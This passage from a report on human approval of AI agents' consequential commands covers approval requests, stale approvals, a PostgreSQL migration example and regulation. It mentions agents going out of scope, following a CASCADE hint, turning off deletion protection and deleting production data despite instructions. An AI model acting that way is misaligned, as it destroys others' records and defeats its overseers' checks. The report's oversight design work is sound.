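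Surveys do give rates, but usually as a share of companies rather than of commands. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) is one example. If every company's agents had run 10,000 commands, each with the same independent chance of going out of scope, 65% would imply about one out-of-scope action in 9,500 commands. If they had run a million each, it would be about one in 950,000. Many of those actions may also have done no harm.

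Complete session logs are more useful, because they include the sessions where nothing went wrong. Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. This rate is only a rough guide to p, because it is per session rather than per command and leaves out damage that nobody complained about. A company could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of its own agents' commands for harm, including harm that nobody reported.

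### Losses that an average hides

The rule works best for losses that a company could absorb many times. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 the same as a 1 in a million chance of losing $5 million, because both average $5 per command. A company with $500,000 in the bank would survive the first loss but not the second. For losses that could end a business, limiting what the agent can reach makes more sense than relying on an estimate of p that nobody can test.

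The rule also gives the wrong answer when the person using it bears only part of the loss. If a developer would pay $5,000 of a $50,000 loss, a review looks like a waste of time because it saves the developer only about $0.07, even though it saves everyone affected $0.68 in total.

This is likely to happen often, because many companies are involved in running an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is split among those who develop and deploy an agent. At PocketOS, one company made the model, another made the coding tool, a third hosted the database and a fourth used all three. If each company had considered only its own likely losses, it could have decided that another check wasn't worth paying for.

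Counting all of everyone's losses makes the calculation correct, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is fair. A car rental company that buys reservation software accepts that software sometimes fails, but it probably hasn't agreed to the risk that an agent will delete its bookings with a command nobody read. The software company benefits from faster work, while its customers bear much of the risk.

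Customers never had a say in what human administrators typed either, and no company could consult them about every command. This is a convincing reason to let an agent make small changes without review if the company can reverse them before anyone notices. It is much less convincing when an action could permanently destroy other people's records, since a check takes the company only ten minutes and the customers can't do it themselves.

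## Review practices before a consequential command runs

A reviewer can do a useful check in ten minutes only if the facts are ready at the start. A reviewer who first has to find out which database a command will reach, and whether there is a backup, may need an hour or may approve the command without checking it.

To see what good preparation involves, suppose a small online shop keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database. The table `orders` holds current orders, and `orders_old` holds 18,204 orders from the shop's previous website. Nothing writes to `orders_old` any more, so a developer asks an agent to combine the two tables and delete the old one. The shop and its figures are invented, but PostgreSQL behaves as described.

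### Agreeing the plan and sorting its actions

The agent needs less access to plan this job than to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorizing limited exploration first and treating any further access as a separate request. The developer could first give the agent a credential that lets it read the structure of the production database but not change anything.

The agent then proposes a plan: copy the old orders into `orders`, switch the shop's reports to the combined table, and delete `orders_old`. The developer can correct the approach at this point, but Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a command's arguments. Accepting the plan therefore shouldn't count as approving the deletion. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that publish reports, in which each approval covers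 one type of decision about one version of a document.

Next, the developer sorts the actions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For the shop, the result might look like this:

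| Action | How to undo it | What it affects | When a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the scripts and tests | Revert a commit | Project folder | With the finished work |
| Run the scripts on a disposable copy of the database | Delete the copy | The copy | With the finished work |
| Copy the old orders into `orders` | Delete the copied rows | Live shop | Before it runs |
| Switch the reports to the combined table | Put the previous version back | Live shop | Before it runs |
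| Delete `orders_old` | Restore a backup | Live shop | Before it runs, with a second person |

The first two rows probably cover nearly all the commands in the job. These commands can run without prompts in a sandbox the developer has tested, and the developer can review the scripts and test results together at the end.

Huang and Zhou warn that broad categories block safe work and very fine ones are hard to maintain. A small team could probably manage by asking only whether it can undo an action in a few minutes and whether the action affects anyone outside the project. If nobody knows the answer, the action belongs with those that need a preview.

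### Previewing the change

The developer restores last night's backup to a disposable database, and the agent runs its scripts there. The restore takes 38 minutes, so the developer knows the backup works and roughly how long a recovery would take. The copy contains real customer data, so it should stay in the sandbox with the network off.

When the agent runs `DROP TABLE orders_old` on the copy, PostgreSQL returns an error because `tax_report`, a view (a saved query) that the shop's accountant uses, depends on the table. The error message includes a hint to use `DROP ... CASCADE`, which also deletes the dependent objects. A persistent agent may well follow the hint, and the command will then succeed.

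A list of tables and views from before and after the run exposes the problem, because two objects are missing and the plan mentioned only one. The agent rewrites `tax_report` to use `orders` and removes `CASCADE`, so PostgreSQL will refuse again if anything else depends on the table. The final script also checks that the copying worked:

```
BEGIN;
LOCK TABLE orders_old;
DO $$
BEGIN
  IF EXISTS (
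    SELECT order_no, placed_on, total FROM orders_old
    EXCEPT
    SELECT order_no, placed_on, total FROM orders
  ) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Some old orders are missing from orders';
  END IF;
END $$;
DROP TABLE orders_old;
COMMIT;
```

The part between `SELECT` and `THEN` looks for old orders that have no match in the combined table. This version compares three columns to keep the example short, but a real check should compare every column. PostgreSQL treats everything between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` as a single change, so it keeps the table if the check fails.

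### A poor approval request and a better one

With the script ready, the agent could ask for approval like this:

```
Allow this command?
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f 0042_drop_orders_old.sql
```

The reviewer can't tell which database `DATABASE_URL` refers to, what the file contains or whether there is a backup. A better request answers these questions:

```
Action:         Delete the table orders_old
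Database:       shop-main, PRODUCTION (project 7f3a)
Script:         0042_drop_orders_old.sql, commit 9c41e7b
Will change:    1 table deleted, containing 18,204 orders
Won't change:   All other tables and views
Checked:        All 18,204 orders match their copies (14:05 today)
Can't undo:     The table can come back only from a backup
Backup:         02:00 today, in a separate account
Last restored:  Today, to a test database, in 38 minutes
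If refused:     The old table stays and the shop keeps working
Valid for:      One run before 16:00, if the script and the
                database structure stay the same
```

Comparing the "Won't change" line with the preview would have exposed the `CASCADE` mistake, and a program can make that comparison. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which uses a specification for each task that lists the target, the permitted changes and whatever must remain unchanged. The researchers wrote the specifications for their approval experiments by hand, which would be too much work for every command but seems reasonable for deleting a production table.

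"If refused" is there because a reviewer may otherwise assume that saying no will break something. Here, refusing only leaves the shop with slightly less free disk space.

A script should fill in the facts wherever possible. If the agent mistakes its environment for staging, it will probably write "staging" in the request. A script can instead query the database for its identity over the connection that the deletion will use. The reviewer should still confirm at least one important fact independently, for example by opening the backup account and looking for the 02:00 copy.

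*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests that several commands can share one approval request if they carry out a single decision. The developer could approve copying the orders and switching the reports with one request, since both are easy to undo. The deletion should have its own request because it is harder to undo and is not urgent.

### When an approval should lapse

According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), "An approval can be authentic yet stale." Suppose the reviewer approves the deletion at 14:10 but the script doesn't run until 15:50. In the meantime, a colleague might have edited the script or created another view that uses the table.

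Terraform's saved plans are a good model for dealing with this. The workflow has three commands:

```
terraform plan -destroy -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

Terraform users can split a deletion into three commands. The first saves a plan listing the proposed deletions, the second displays it for review, and the third carries it out. HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, says in *Create a Terraform plan* that applying a saved plan makes only the changes it lists, even if the commands run at different times on different machines.

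*Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains how Terraform detects an outdated plan. Each version of the state file has a "lineage", which identifies the series it belongs to, and a "serial", which increases with each new version. Terraform stores both in the saved plan and compares them with the latest state before applying the plan. If either differs, Terraform does not apply the plan, and the person has to make a new one.

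Saving a plan could have helped Alexey Grigorev. If he had saved one that deleted only the duplicates, and had done so before Claude replaced the state file, Terraform should have rejected it after the replacement. But a plan made after the replacement would have been valid and would have listed the production database for deletion, so somebody would still have had to read it.

A reviewer also has to read a saved Terraform plan before the apply command runs. HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains that Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so an allow rule for `terraform apply` in an agent's permissions would remove the last prompt. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, the company's hosted service never applies a saved plan automatically. It discards the plan if the state changes, and may discard one that nobody confirms within a few weeks.

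Terraform's check also covers only its own state file. If a database was empty when someone planned its deletion but contains customer orders by evening, that file may not have changed, and Terraform could still apply the plan. The shop's script avoids this problem by comparing the orders themselves just before deleting the table.

EffectMatch ties each approval to more conditions, including the target, the values, the task's current state and an expiry time, and allows the approval to be used only once. For example, if someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment.

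A time limit alone isn't enough, because some systems change much faster than others. *Approved Too Late* (2026) tested five simulated systems that adjust themselves and found that, after the same delay, the correct verdict changed for between 5.3% and 48.4% of actions, depending on the system. These weren't coding agents, but the shop faces the same problem, since a one-hour limit may be fine for a table that nobody uses and far too long for live stock levels.

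*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories in which a product did more than an approval covered, or an approval remained in effect after a relevant change.

If approvals lapse too easily, people must answer the same question repeatedly. In the forum thread, the user kansberry complained that plans became stale even though nothing in the state file had changed. An approval should lapse only when something changes that would alter the reviewer's decision. For the shop, that includes a new view that depends on `orders_old`, but not a new order in `orders`.

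### Running the approved command and checking the result

The program that runs the script should use the approved commit, so that it doesn't run later edits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the complete tool call when it asks for approval and resumes with the same values. This keeps the command the same, but the environment may still have changed. The system in *Right to History* (2026) resubmits the held action after approval and checks the agent's permissions again. If nobody answers before a time limit, it treats the request as refused. A good system would probably combine the two approaches.

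Approval buttons don't always work as people expect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that the approved work remained unfinished in seven of the 300 approvals it tested. It also found that four public workflows built with the automation tool n8n carried out the protected action after someone clicked "Reject". Anyone setting up an approval step should therefore test both approval and rejection with a harmless action.

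After the deletion, the developer checks that only `orders_old` has disappeared, that the combined table still has all 18,204 old orders, and that `tax_report` gives the same totals as before. If the connection failed partway through, the developer needs to check the database before trying again, because a timeout doesn't show whether the command ran. The shop should keep the backup at least until the accountant has used the new report, since some mistakes go unnoticed for weeks.

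### Barriers that don't depend on attention

Careful reviewers still miss things, so a consequential command should also have to get past something that works when nobody is paying attention.

| Barrier | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production credentials that the agent doesn't hold | The agent changing production directly | A mistake in an approved script |
| Deletion protection | Deletion of a whole database or server | Deletion of tables or rows inside it |
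| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss during the waiting period | The outage, or a deletion that nobody notices in time |
| Backups under a separate account | Loss of the database and its backups together | Data added since the last backup |
| A second person for production changes | One person approving a change alone | A mistake that neither person notices |

The shop can keep the production password in a release job, a program that runs approved scripts. The agent submits a script, a colleague approves it, and the job runs it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe a narrower option, in which the agent receives a credential just before an action and only for that action.

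Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns it off. It helps only if the agent's account can't change the setting. Otherwise, a persistent agent might treat the refusal like any other error and turn the setting off.

Before deleting `orders_old`, the shop can rename it and wait a week, which takes little effort. Any forgotten program that queries the table by its old name will then fail, and the developer can fix the problem by changing the name back.

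PocketOS and Grigorev both lost their automated backups along with their databases. Keeping backups in a separate account prevents this if the agent cannot access that account.

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of harmful commands, together they catch 96%. The real figure will probably be lower because both people read the same request and may share the same assumptions. Dividing the work may help, with one person checking the script and the other checking the target and the backup.

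A written instruction such as "never delete production data" isn't a barrier of this kind. It often helps, as it did in Lim and Neo's tests, but only if the agent retains it, interprets it correctly and identifies the database as production. It didn't stop Replit's agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that instructions alone can't guarantee an agent's behavior, so the limits have to come from outside the model. They are mainly concerned with agents that learn to evade oversight, but the argument is just as strong for accidental mistakes.

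### What the reviewer needs

The release job is only a formality unless the colleague who approves the script can reject it. Zhu and Cai say that a person overseeing an agent must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the work, revoke credentials and restore a safe state. Without these powers, a reviewer can be blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis that calls such a person a "liability sponge".

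The reviewer also needs time set aside for reading requests, and few enough of them to read each one properly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, practice without AI, shifts for long tasks and rotation between different kinds of work. At the shop, the reviewer could practice by writing a small migration by hand every month or two and restoring a backup personally.

Ideally, the reviewer would be someone who doesn't benefit from the action being approved. A small team may not have anyone completely independent, but it can at least avoid measuring reviewers by how many requests they clear.

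One suggestion is for reviewers to write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, which would take about a minute. A reviewer who had written "one table deleted, no views affected" would have a good chance of noticing the `CASCADE` mistake in the preview.

There is little direct evidence that these practices work for people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues base most of their recommendations on research into automation and human-computer interaction, propose a few methods of their own, and call for tests of the whole approach. Breaks and rotation seem like sensible precautions, but nobody yet knows how many additional dangerous commands a rested reviewer would catch.

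A company can test its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject requests, and re-examining a sample of their decisions. It also recommends planting requests that contain a serious error but are blocked from taking effect. If reviewers routinely approve these, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states.

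The planted requests are probably the most useful of these measures, because a fast approval may mean either that the reviewer didn't read the request or that the request was clear. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the numbers. Reviewers who miss a planted request should get a break or more training, since punishing them would encourage them to reject anything unfamiliar.

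### Guidance from Singapore and the EU

In May 2026, AI safety experts met in Singapore to agree on research priorities and ways to manage the risks of agents. According to the resulting guidance, published in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, people can't approve every action when agents carry out long and complex tasks. The guidance recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The Singapore government's framework lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and user-set limits.

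The experts also want agents to earn autonomy. The people in charge can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for frequent, reversible actions, because a team can collect a long record and recover from the occasional failure. It makes less sense for rare, destructive ones. If the shop's agent completed one such migration a month for a year without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in five. The record also applies only to that setup, since a new model or harness may behave differently.

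The main EU legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*). It requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, override it and stop it in a safe state. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A person doesn't have to approve every action, but two people must confirm certain biometric identifications, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

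Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that tidies a shop's database would normally not be classed as high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the start date for the high-risk rules has also been postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

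For agents that count as high-risk, Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards, such as a change to a production database, may not satisfy Article 14. If the company's risk assessment finds an unacceptable remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the system needs a way for people to intervene before the agent acts. Even an expensive loss of the company's own data wouldn't necessarily meet that test.

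Article 14 also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act doesn't adequately address how design and context cause this bias. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, which gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

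The Singapore guidance is more useful for deciding where to put an approval step because it deals directly with agents, although it is voluntary. Article 14 will be binding but covers fewer systems, and its stop button is of limited use against a deletion that takes nine seconds. Its requirement to stop in a safe state is more helpful because it encourages designs like the shop's script, which leaves the database unchanged if it is interrupted.

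### Keeping the agent working while it waits

People adopt agents to save time, and waiting for human review reduces that saving. If every production command needed two reviewers, some teams would be better off doing the work themselves.

Most commands in the shop's migration run without a prompt. The developer answers two requests, one for the copying and the reports and another for the deletion. Preparing a good request takes some effort, but a script can do most of it, and the team can reuse the script for later migrations.

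The agent can keep working while it waits for approval. Nannini and colleagues propose holding only the steps that depend on the action under review. While the action on `orders_old` awaits review, the agent can update the documentation or fix an unrelated bug. After the reviewer responds, the system checks the dependent steps again before running them, because conditions may have changed.

The agent should also ask early. If it has 40 minutes of unrelated work left and the reviewer takes 30 minutes to answer, asking first causes no delay, while asking last adds 30 minutes to the job. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of agents that are missing information and also concludes that an agent with other work should ask a person right away, while one with nothing else to do may be better off looking for the answer first.

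The drawback is that agents with plenty of other work will ask people more often, which conflicts with keeping requests few. Grouping related actions helps, but a reviewer who oversees ten busy agents could still have a long queue. An approval given early also has more time to go out of date, so the final check before execution matters more.

Holding only dependent steps also assumes that somebody knows the dependencies. The original plan didn't mention that `tax_report` relied on `orders_old`, and the developer learned this only from the preview. If the agent can't tell whether a step depends on the held action, it should hold that step too. For tightly connected work, such as repairing a live database during an outage, this may leave very little for the agent to do safely while it waits.
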